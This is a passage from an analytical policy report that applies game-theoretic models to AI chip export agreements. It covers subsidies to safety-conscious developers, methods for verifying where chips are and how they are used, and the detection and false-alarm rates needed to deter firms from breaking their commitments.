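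Chips become obsolete, which gives their suppliers the leverage already seen in the Gulf. A country with enough plutonium for ten bombs, by contrast, can keep it for decades after its suppliers leave. Regular deliveries of new chips also resemble the yearly payments in Spaniel's model, which remain effective because the supplier can stop them. Models of repeated play are suited to studying how long that keeps both sides honest.

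Because model weights can be copied, confiscating a developer's chips does not remove a forbidden model once the developer has trained it and moved the weights abroad. Withholding chips still limits the damage, since running the model for many users takes many chips. But to prevent the damage, inspectors have to detect the violation before training ends, whereas nuclear inspectors who find a secret plant late may still be able to stop the next bomb.

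The two bargains also bind different parties. The NPT binds states, which can withdraw from the treaty, as North Korea announced it would in 2003, but cannot relocate, and the IAEA still knows where their reactors are. A firm that wants to avoid inspection can set up a company in another country, rent chips there and send its weights over the internet. An agreement with the firm alone covers only the sites and subsidiaries named in it, so a state that supplies chips has to apply its controls based on the parent company, as the Diffusion Rule did, or get the host government to impose the same duties on whoever runs the data centre.

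However, a firm is easier to punish than a state. No court can force a sovereign state to admit inspectors, but a company's executives, bank accounts and contracts are subject to ordinary law. For example, Microsoft can reportedly take G42 to arbitration in London. A firm that posts a bond before it receives chips can lose the money even if it later relocates.

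## Whether giving chips to the more careful developer makes AI safer

Even when a state knows which developer is committed, giving that developer more chips may lead its competitors to spend less on safety. The state's gain of 4 from supplying the committed developer in the earlier examples depends on nobody else reacting.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between developers who buy compute at a price that an outsider, such as a government, can change. A chip licence works much like a price cut for a firm that would otherwise have to rent scarce capacity. The outsider can see what kind of developer it is dealing with, so the analysis covers what happens after screening.

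### How the race works

Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety. With *y* units for performance and *x* units for safety, it gets

performance *m* = *By*ᵝ and safety *s* = *Ax*ᵅ / *m*ᶿ.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each task, while α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves the results. θ measures the trade-off between the two tasks and is high if better systems are much harder to make safe. It can be low or even negative where customers insist on safety, as they do with self-driving cars.

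Safety is expressed as odds, so an *s* of 9 means a 90% chance that the developer does not cause a disaster. In the main version of the model any developer can cause one. The chance that nobody does, σ, is therefore the product of *s*/(1 + *s*) for all developers. A developer's chance of winning, *w*, is its share of total performance, and its payoff is

σ*w* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*).

The prize is worth 1, the developer loses *d* if there is a disaster, and *r* is the price of compute. In a second version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so σ is the average of the developers' chances of avoiding one, weighted by how likely each is to win.

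These equations have no neat general solution, so Jensen and colleagues searched for equilibria by computer. Their program starts with a guess, finds each developer's best reply to the others' previous choices, and repeats until the choices stop changing. They tested each claim at many parameter values, but acknowledge that this does not prove the claims, since the model could behave differently at untested values.

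### When expensive compute is safer

If all developers are identical and pay the same price for compute, a higher price makes a disaster less likely when θ is above α/β and more likely when θ is below it. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a developer with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster doubles its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90% to about 86%, because the added risk from higher performance outweighs the benefit of more safety work. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 91%. A lower price encourages this kind of expansion, so it makes a disaster more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

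Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off between safety and performance is probably the more likely case. If the trade-off is steep enough, the 2026 chip shortage makes AI a little safer, and a state that ended the shortage for everyone would increase the danger even if every buyer were honest.

### Subsidising one developer

In all the cases Jensen and colleagues tested, a large enough subsidy to a single developer made disaster very unlikely, whether or not that developer was the more careful one. This held provided that a disaster would leave the developers worse off. Once rivals can hardly compete, the subsidised developer needs less compute for performance and can invest heavily in safety.

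Smaller subsidies can do harm. The recipient can put more compute into safety, but its rivals fall further behind and may take compute away from safety to keep up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has a 90% chance, for an overall chance of 85.5%. A subsidy raises the careful developer's chance to 97%, but the rival reduces its safety work and its chance falls to 85%. The overall chance drops to about 82.5%, even though the recipient used its chips responsibly.

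The same response does less damage if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the subsidy also raises the careful developer's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, overall safety improves from 92.5% to 93.4%, because the careless rival wins less often.

Whether a subsidy makes AI safer also depends on why the developer is careful. Jensen and colleagues first consider a developer that believes safety is hard to achieve, competing with one that believes it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two disagree strongly enough, it is better to subsidise the developer that believes safety is hard. If they disagree only a little, it can be better to subsidise the other one. If any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer may not be better even when the two disagree strongly.

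They also consider a developer that would lose more from a disaster than its rival. In one set of tests it stood to lose twice as much, and halving the price of compute for the less worried rival produced more safety at every value of θ than halving it for the worried developer. The less worried developer reacts more strongly to competition and cuts safety sharply if it falls behind. If it gets the subsidy, it has less reason to cut safety, and the worried developer will not sacrifice much safety to catch up. With other parameter values, subsidising the worried developer was better when θ was high.

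*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post on Jensen's website, also argues that a careful developer that has to pay more for compute cuts performance relatively more than safety. If one developer must pay a higher price, charging the careful one may therefore be safer, though the post warns against treating this as a general rule. A state that rewards careful developers with chips instead makes compute cheaper for them.

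When the trade-off is steep, helping a committed developer that is behind its rival narrows the gap between them and encourages both to cut corners. Jensen and colleagues tested a case where one developer was twice as productive at performance as its rival. At moderately high values of θ, halving the price for the more productive developer alone gave the best result. At still higher values, subsidising neither developer was best.

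### What the model leaves out

The equations assume that safety improves with compute as regularly as performance does. Many experiments support this pattern for performance, but Jensen and colleagues found far less research on safety. The equations also assume that the size of the prize is fixed. A developer that wanted better systems for their own sake might keep pushing performance after its rivals had dropped out, and even a huge subsidy might not make it safe.

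More important for chip agreements, the model includes no verification. The state sets a price, and the developer divides its compute as it likes. Jensen and colleagues do not model contracts that trade cheap compute for a promised level of safety, or developers that hide their preferences, and leave both to future work. If inspectors could confirm that the extra chips went only to safety research, the chips would not raise the recipient's performance or put its rivals further behind. The harmful subsidies are therefore a much stronger argument against giving chips unconditionally than against giving them on conditions that inspectors can check.

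The model also lets every developer buy as much compute as it wants at the market price. In a shortage, giving chips to one developer leaves fewer for the others, so a smaller grant might be enough to leave rivals unable to compete.

### How rivals respond

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three laboratories that choose how much compute to use to make their models more capable. When one slows down to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

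In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75% if the laboratories race. Making each one devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5% cuts the risk to 53.6%, while a common limit on speed cuts it to 4.1%. Gan borrows the 75% assumption from a forecasting group and also assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, an assumption that favours delay. Still, the comparison suggests that a state should care more about limits on training than about how much compute a recipient devotes to safety. Gan expects that the audits in the White House accord won't slow the race, because each company will still gain as much from speed.

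*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a pattern of play between two firms where the trailing firm always races. The leader races until its capabilities exceed what safety research can handle by a chosen amount, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A committed developer with a long lead could use that lead to pause, but a committed developer that trails would use new chips to catch up.

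Experimental evidence on people in this position is mixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move had a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Participants were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had.

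The effect of falling behind was less certain. In the full analysis, when both players had just played safe, players who were ahead were less likely to play unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when Fernández Domingos and Han also accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to do so again. These findings were exploratory, and the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Playing unsafe also put only that player at risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

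### When the other firm is a partner

A chip recipient may depend on another company's safety work. G42, for example, is building a data centre for OpenAI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a condition on only one partner can make the final product less safe. In the paper's model, a general-purpose developer first invests in an AI model's performance and safety. A specialist then adds to both and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

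The table applies their formulas to their simplest example, in which the firms have equal costs and split the revenue evenly. The units are arbitrary.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety investment | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

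A minimum safety level of 0.4 backfires, even though the product would reach 0.5 without any rule. The developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 in any case, so it stops investing in safety. With strict enough standards for both, each firm can invest more without worrying that the other will do less, and both end up better off. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard backfires whenever costs have the quadratic form they assume and each firm would invest in both safety and performance without regulation.

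*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring. In its model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider invests in safety and then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then make their own safety investments before competing for customers. The firms bear the cost of accidents, so a safer firm has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. This leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees give it only part of the value of its safety work. Subsidies for safety work increase safety, and minimum standards never reduce it, although strict standards may drive the provider out of the market.

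The timing of the bargain probably explains much of the difference. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate fees after the provider has invested, so it can charge for safety work that the firms would otherwise have to do themselves. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the developer and the specialist agree on the revenue split before the developer invests, so the developer earns nothing extra for reducing the specialist's work.

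Tsoy's model provides little reassurance about a race between leading developers. In the model, each firm's safety spending doesn't depend on its rivals', but this result relies on an approximation that holds only if AI gives firms a small cost advantage. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement.

### What to find out before rewarding a committed developer

A state should first ask why the developer finds its commitments easy to keep. The developer may already take the necessary precautions, or it may underestimate the danger. Both kinds of developer would accept inspection, but in the compute-pricing model, a developer that thinks safety is easy can be the wrong one to give chips to. It would help the state tell them apart if it asked what the developer expects to go wrong and how much compute it has set aside for prevention.

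The state also needs to estimate how rivals will respond. Suppose their response lowers its payoff by 2 whichever type of developer gets the chips. In the earlier example, its gain from supplying a committed developer then falls from 4 to 2, and its loss from supplying an uncommitted one rises from 16 to 18. It should then supply only applicants it believes are at least 90% likely to be committed, up from 80%. If the rivals' response lowers its payoff by more than 4, it should refuse even a developer it knows is committed.

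A grant large enough to end the race would avoid this problem, but it would make safety depend on one developer remaining committed. A state that also controls the rivals' chips could take less risk by offering them the same terms and limiting how fast all the developers may train. If the rivals buy chips elsewhere, the state needs to know how far behind they are and how much they could still cut back on safety.

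## What inspectors can detect about exported chips

In the basic model, inspectors had to catch about 43% of cheats to keep uncommitted developers from applying. Whether real inspectors could do that depends on what they are trying to find out. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish where the chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. They rate the effectiveness of ten methods that could be running within about a year as high, medium or low. The ratings are based on judgement, not tests, so nobody can convert "high" into a detection probability.

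BIS, the exporting company or an independent auditor could carry out most of these checks. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, but no accreditation scheme exists yet. The agency has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. They therefore favour methods that let companies and auditors do much of the work.

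### Where the chips are

A delay-based location check times how long a chip takes to answer a message. The manufacturer first updates the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, so the chip can prove its identity with a secret key, and sets up "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using its key, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, no signal is faster, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 150*t* kilometres away. If a server in Abu Dhabi got its answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 600 kilometres of the server, which rules out China.

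A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. An honest owner with a poor connection could set off a false alarm, and inspectors would need another way to confirm where the chip is. The check also works only once chips are installed and connected, so it can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia says it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Two papers that cite the same 2024 study give different cost estimates. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates that setup and maintenance would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the highest figure is little more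 than 1% of the price of the 35,000 chips that G42 was allowed to buy in 2025.

On-site inspection is the most established method. Inspectors first study the export licence, the inventory and a plan of the building. At the site they compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the records, check that the equipment works, take photographs and file a report. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method high but would save it for risky exports, because it takes so much labour. They give live video inspections, which cost less, a medium rating.

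Visits can also fail. A US indictment from 2026 alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro deceived inspectors about equipment that had already gone to China. Inspectors also need to know what should be in the building. BIS has records of what exporters have shipped over the years, but these may differ from what a site holds today. Data centres with validated status had to keep inventory logs, but BIS abolished that status in November 2026.

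Random return requests would spare inspectors the journey. BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner a day or two to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. It would first need a central register of chips and their owners. Part of the detection probability then follows from arithmetic. If a fraction *f* of a large stock is missing and BIS asks for *n* chips, the chance that it asks for at least one missing chip is

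1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Fifty requests have a 92% chance of detecting at least one missing chip if one in 20 is missing, but only a 39% chance if one in 100 is. The same calculation applies to the serial numbers that inspectors sample on a visit. It assumes that the register is complete and that staff can recognise a substitute, so the true probability would be lower.

The burden on owners would be modest. Staff at one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 export-controlled chips already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. An honest owner could still miss the deadline if a courier was late. Avellar and Grunewald do not estimate how often that would happen, but they propose that a missed deadline lead to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty.

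### Who uses them

Exporters already run "know-your-customer" checks, as banks do. Avellar and Grunewald propose a stricter version for risky sales. The exporter would collect the buyer's ownership structure, directors, sites and intended use. It would compare the names with US sanctions and export-control lists, usually with commercial software that also searches company filings for hidden links. It would then certify to BIS that it had resolved anything suspicious.

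An auditor can verify afterwards that the exporter did these checks properly. BIS would also compare the certificates with licences and shipping records to find large customers without a certificate. Both the checks and the audits get a medium rating. The software depends on the quality of its data, and a well-hidden owner may not appear in any public filing. Avellar and Grunewald give no figures for what the checks cost, or for how often they miss a front company or flag an innocent buyer.

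These checks take place before the sale, so they help establish a buyer's type but cannot detect a later change of plan. They also cover only the buyer. If the buyer is a cloud company that rents out its chips, somebody has to check its customers as well, and usually only the cloud company can.

### What the chips compute

The simplest check on how chips are used compares the customer's stated use with its known business. A small biology laboratory that orders enough chips for a frontier model should prompt questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low because a plausible business doesn't prove what the customer runs on the chips.

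An audit of computing records goes further. The cloud company collects its allocation logs and bills for each customer and calculates

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time,

where speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the share of that speed actually achieved. It adds up each customer's jobs, compares the total with the hours billed, and reports to BIS or an auditor twice a year. A thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% for 30 days, perform about 10²⁴ operations. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model was a hundred times higher.

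If the company can't measure utilisation, it has to assume a figure. Assuming 30% when the true figure is 40% would miss a quarter of the computing, so a limit on training needs a margin for error. The United States did not directly regulate cloud access when Avellar and Grunewald wrote, and they described these audits as a tool for future rules. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power has made the audits more relevant.

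A total does not show whether the customer was training a model, but software classifiers can often detect training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who try to disguise their workloads.

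Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose operators declare that 1,000 clusters are not training models, but 20 of them are, and the classifier is 95% accurate for both groups. It flags 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of its alarms are correct. A state that withdrew chips after every alarm would mostly punish honest firms. Ansari finds no published false-alarm rate for methods that rely on power use alone.

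Inspectors need evidence about the computation itself to learn which model a firm trained and on what data, but the details of that computation are what firms most want to keep secret. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a way to check the computation without exposing those secrets. As a model trains, the developer's equipment produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties the developer to particular data and programs without revealing them. The developer later loads the files into a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. If the files match the code, the centre runs the agreed tests on them and releases only the result.

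Human inspectors could help with ambiguous cases, but they would remember what they saw, whereas operators can wipe a computer's memory after a test. Harack and colleagues would therefore let an inspector report only whether the firm had complied.

Some chips already have security features that could produce these commitments. According to Ansari, though, current versions cannot cover a job that runs on many chips at once, as every frontier training run does. Separate devices attached to the network are an alternative, and Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might have them ready in several months. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious work. States can already verify chip transfers, provided the supplier can tolerate the remaining risk of misuse. A compute-access agreement with safety conditions combines a transfer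 with rules on computing, so for now a state can check the transfer much better than the conditions.

### Where the assessments disagree

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine similar methods, but they ask whether an international agreement could still be enforced as the number of chips needed for dangerous AI falls. The table compares their view with the other two.

| Method | Avellar and Grunewald | Ansari | Koopmanschap and Barten |
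|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location checks | New, high effectiveness | Near-term | Part of chip tracking, which they consider sufficient |
| On-site inspection | Established, high effectiveness | Deployable now | Part of site monitoring, which they consider sufficient |
| Customer checks | Established, medium effectiveness | Near-term for cloud companies | Listed, not rated |
| Computing records | New, medium effectiveness | Deployable now | Listed, not rated |
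| Counters built into chips | Not covered | Need research and development | Part of site monitoring |
| Power monitoring | Not covered | Deployable now for rough detection | Weak at small sites |

Some of these differences are about wording. Ansari calls computing records deployable because cloud companies already keep them, while Avellar and Grunewald call the audits new because no export authority uses them. Chip exporters have established customer checks, but cloud companies would still have to coordinate theirs.

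Researchers disagree about monitoring declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, power measurements and controls on the chips to be enough. Ansari finds that the tools an international treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, tamper-resistant counters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

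Koopmanschap and Barten can be more optimistic because they allow inspectors to switch a site off whenever doubts remain. That would prevent a violation, but a firm that has paid for its chips could not use them while the site was off. Ansari's standard is more useful for a bargain that both sides want to keep.

Ansari considers power monitoring well suited to a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten object that it needs help from local electricity companies, and that even a large AI site can look like a factory or a cryptocurrency mine in the records.

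### Chips that nobody has declared

All of these methods except power monitoring start from chips or customers that somebody already knows about. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split the task into checking that a firm's declared computing follows the rules and checking that the firm has declared all of its computing. They point out that a cheat will choose whichever route is watched least. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones, a cheat would use a hidden site and face a 20% chance of being caught.

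Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other methods do. A data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One image classifier found every such site in its test set but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a rate, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm figure. They warn that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single analysis, and they cannot rule out that a determined owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

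The November 2026 rule applies to sites with about 750 H100s or more, but satellites can reliably find only much larger sites. BIS therefore has to learn about most sites near the threshold from sales records, customer checks and informants.

Ownership records account for more chips than satellite images do. The research group Epoch AI has catalogued sites that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has traced 78% of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that more work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A state that supplies chips is in a better position than a treaty body because it can record each chip before delivery, but it still can't see what a firm it supplies does with chips from another supplier.

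Inspectors can also learn about violations from employees, through whistleblower programmes and interviews. These need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could be ready soonest. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal they are. National intelligence agencies can also look for hidden sites without the other side's consent, but they may be unable to share their evidence.

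### Which promises can be checked

| Commitment | Best available check | What is missing | Error figures in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the chips at agreed sites | Location checks, inspections, random returns | A complete register of chips | None measured; sampling odds can be calculated |
| Keep barred users out | Customer checks and audits | Reliable ownership data | None |
| Limit the size of training runs | Computing records, workload classifiers | Proof of what ran, and sight of undeclared chips | 95% accuracy with cooperative users |
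| Report large runs and customers | Comparison with bills and power use | The same | None for power use alone |
| Test models before release | Outside testers; later, commitments and a neutral data centre | Proof that the released model is the one they tested | None |
| Develop AI safely | None | An agreed definition | Not applicable |

It is less clear whether inspectors can verify compliance with security standards. An outside assessor can confirm that a site has guards and access logs, a check the Diffusion Rule would have required every year, but Baker and colleagues do not claim that their methods can verify a company's cybersecurity in general.

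Whether inspectors can detect a violation depends on its size as well as its kind. Baker and colleagues consider only computing that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. Methods based on samples and estimates can miss smaller violations because these look like ordinary measurement error. A promise not to train a frontier model is therefore easier to check than a promise not to adapt an existing model for a dangerous purpose, which may need far less computing.

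A promise to develop AI safely fails for a different reason. Inspectors could in principle prove that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, or that it scored below a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. But Baker and colleagues treat showing that models within those limits are safe as an unsolved problem, partly because existing tests of risk are limited. A state can instead ask for something inspectors can confirm, such as a named set of tests before each release, but a firm could comply and still release a dangerous model.

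## Keeping the agreement over repeated play

Each year, a developer that passed every test at the start still decides whether to keep its promises, and the state decides whether to keep supplying it with chips. Because the state can withhold next year's chips, inspectors may need to catch far fewer violations to deter cheating than they would in a single round.

### When keeping the promises pays

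Suppose the agreement is worth *c* a year to a firm that complies and *d* a year to a firm that cheats undetected. If the agreement breaks down, the firm gets *n* a year, perhaps by using a rival's chips. The state follows a trigger strategy, in which it permanently stops supplying chips after the first reported violation.

A firm that cheats for one year gains *d* − *c* immediately. With probability *p* inspectors catch it, and from the next year onwards it loses *c* − *n* every year. At a discount factor of δ, that loss is worth δ(*c* − *n*)/(1 − δ) today. Complying pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives

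δ*p*(*c* − *n*) ≥ (1 − δ)(*d* − *c*).

With the invented values *c* = 3, *d* = 5, *n* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the firm gains 2 by cheating and loses 18 in present value if caught. *p* must therefore be at least about 0.11, which means inspectors need to catch only one violation in nine. Cheating every year is no better for the firm than cheating once, because it faces the same choice each year.

With these payoffs, the detection probability needed to deter a firm equals the yearly return it demands for waiting. This is about 11% for a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 and 30% for a start-up whose investors want 30% a year. A firm that expects to be bankrupt by next year may be impossible to deter.

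Doubts about whether the state's policy will last have the same effect as impatience. A 10% chance each year that a new government scraps the agreement lowers the firm's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81 and more than doubles the required detection probability, to 23%. The US government announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule only four months after publishing it.

A rival supplier also weakens the threat. If it raises *n* from 1 to 2, inspectors have to catch 22% of violations, and if it raises *n* to 3, the firm loses nothing if the agreement ends. Inspectors also have to catch 22% if the firm expects the state to overlook half of the violations they report. That expectation may be reasonable, because a state that profits from the trade will be tempted to forgive violations.

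### False alarms

If inspectors also report violations that never happened, an honest firm will eventually lose its chips too. With a false-alarm rate of *ε*, the agreement survives each year with probability 1 − *ε* if the firm complies and 1 − *p* if it cheats. Compared with getting *n* from the start, compliance is worth (*c* − *n*)/(1 − δ(1 − *ε*)). Cheating every year is worth (*d* − *n*)/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)). Compliance therefore pays if

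(*c* − *n*)/(1 − δ(1 − *ε*)) ≥ (*d* − *n*)/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)).

In this example, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required detection probability from 11% to 21%, and each further percentage point of false alarms raises it by two more points. Once the false-alarm rate passes 44%, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because an honest firm expects too little future benefit from the agreement.

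Honest firms bear much of the loss from false alarms. Without false alarms, the agreement is worth 20 more to them than having no agreement. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is worth only 13.8 more, and about 40% of agreements with honest firms end within ten years. Nobody has measured either rate for real chip inspections.

### Suspending a firm instead of expelling it

Cartels face the same difficulty. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to hold back production but can observe only the market price. A low price may mean that a member has cheated or that demand is weak. The firms therefore cooperate while the price stays above a threshold. If it falls below, they start a price war, competing normally for a fixed number of periods before cooperating again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war is caused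 by weak demand. The firms must still carry out these price wars, because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

A state could likewise suspend deliveries for a few years after a report. The table extends the example, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and the firm getting 1 a year while deliveries are suspended.

| Length of suspension | Detection probability needed | Value of the agreement to an honest firm |
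|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None is enough | – |
| 3 years | 51% | 27.8 |
| 5 years | 37% | 26.9 |
| 10 years | 27% | 25.5 |
| Permanent | 21% | 23.8 |

Without false alarms, the agreement would be worth 30. A one-year suspension is too short because the firm loses at most 1.8 in present value, less than the 2 it gains by cheating. Among longer suspensions, the shorter ones harm honest firms less but deter cheating only if inspectors are good at detecting it.

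The state also decides how much evidence counts as a violation. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti studied this choice for cartels in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986). Pearce later explained, in comments reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that punishing mildly on a wide range of evidence generally wastes value because a wide range is worse at distinguishing good conduct from bad.

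Chip inspections could follow the same logic. Suppose inspectors using a low standard of evidence catch 50% of cheats and accuse 5% of honest firms, while those using a high standard catch 25% and accuse 0.5%. With the low standard, the state needs a suspension of at least four years, and the agreement is worth 27.3 to an honest firm. With the high standard, the state can expel firms permanently, and the agreement is worth 29.1. Honest firms therefore do better under the high standard despite its harsher penalty, provided inspectors accuse only 0.5% of them.

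### What the folk theorem promises

According to the folk theorem, patient players who repeat a game endlessly can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends this result to players who see only noisy public evidence of what the others have done.

The central condition is that a deviation by one player must not produce the same pattern of evidence as a deviation by any other. Suppose a site holds fewer chips than the register lists. The firm may have diverted some, or the state may have delivered too few. If the records support both explanations equally, the condition fails.

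Identifying the culprit matters because a penalty aimed at that party can transfer value to the other side instead of destroying it. A price war, by contrast, hurts every member of a cartel, including those that kept to the agreement. In 1986 Radner, Myerson and Maskin gave an example of a partnership that stayed inefficient however patient its members were, when they could observe only their joint results.

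A fine is the simplest such transfer. With a 50% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fine of about 4.9 would deter the firm as well as a four-year suspension does, and the chips would keep running. But a state that collects fines gains from false alarms, so an independent body should decide whether a violation took place.

The theorem doesn't specify how patient the players must be in a particular case, so a discount factor of 0.9 may be too low. It also doesn't predict which outcome they will reach, and permanent breakdown is usually an equilibrium too. The theorem requires public evidence, but the terms of the Gulf agreements and any inspection findings are secret.

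The game must also have no known end, such as an announced date for the state's last shipment. In the final year the state has no future deliveries to withhold, so the firm cheats. Both sides foresee this, so the threat to withhold deliveries doesn't deter cheating in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

### Two powers and a sealed processor

Several models apply similar reasoning to AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines agreements that rely on a proposed device called a flexHEG. The device would add a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had computed or block forbidden computations.

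In their model, two major powers have already signed an agreement, and each chooses between keeping it and secretly breaking it. Once one side detects a violation, both abandon all limits and race. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth *W*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability *h*, and the side that cheats first wins with probability *v*, cooperation is stable when

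*W*(1 − *h*)*v* < 1.

Faster detection helps by lowering *v*, the cheat's chance of winning. If the other side learns of the violation at once, *v* is close to one half, but a long undetected head start could bring it close to 1. Aarne and Petrie take *W* as at most 1.5 and *h* as at least 10%, so cooperation holds as long as *v* is below 74%. At *W* = 2, the limit drops to 56%.

If a race is dangerous enough, cooperation should hold even when a cheater is sure to win. Aarne and Petrie put the threshold for *h*, the chance of catastrophe, at 1/*W*, where *W* is the value of victory, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*. The difference matters when victory is very valuable. At *W* = 4, the stated threshold is 25%, while the inequality gives 75%.

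Their comparison of two uses of the device is more informative than the numbers. If the processors only report violations, the other side can respond quickly, but both sides still own unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race. If the processors block violations, cheating is harder, but a state that finds a way around them gets a bigger lead because its rival's chips remain locked.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by humans to destruction by AI, so treating the two as equally bad makes cheating look less attractive than it is. If defeat were worth half as much as cooperation, the 74% limit would fall to 61%. They also treat a wide range of conduct, from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre, as a single choice. They suggest that in practice a state caught cheating might win back trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive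 inspections. That would be a limited punishment like those in the cartel models, and it would also produce better evidence.

### Shared technology as a reason for restraint

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, a leading state shares discoveries with a laggard that stays out of the race. The bargain depends on repeated dealings between the two. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may be the transformative one that ends the game. Research may also cause an accident that hurts both states. The leader then decides how much of its knowledge to share.

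Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between leader and laggard stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts researching, they race from then on. As long as both comply, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing its own research, and the leader is certain to arrive first.

In one example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative, and the discount factor is 0.95. After a transformative discovery, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. If the loser loses only 1 per period,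 the bargain fails at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share in order to avoid one.

The bargain can survive without monitoring the laggard. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, and only an accident would reveal it. For some parameter values it still prefers not to, because it would spend money on discoveries that the leader will share anyway. In the notation used for firms, sharing makes *d* smaller than *c*, so the state doesn't need to detect cheating. A state could try this with chips by giving a developer supervised access to whatever it would otherwise be tempted to build in secret.

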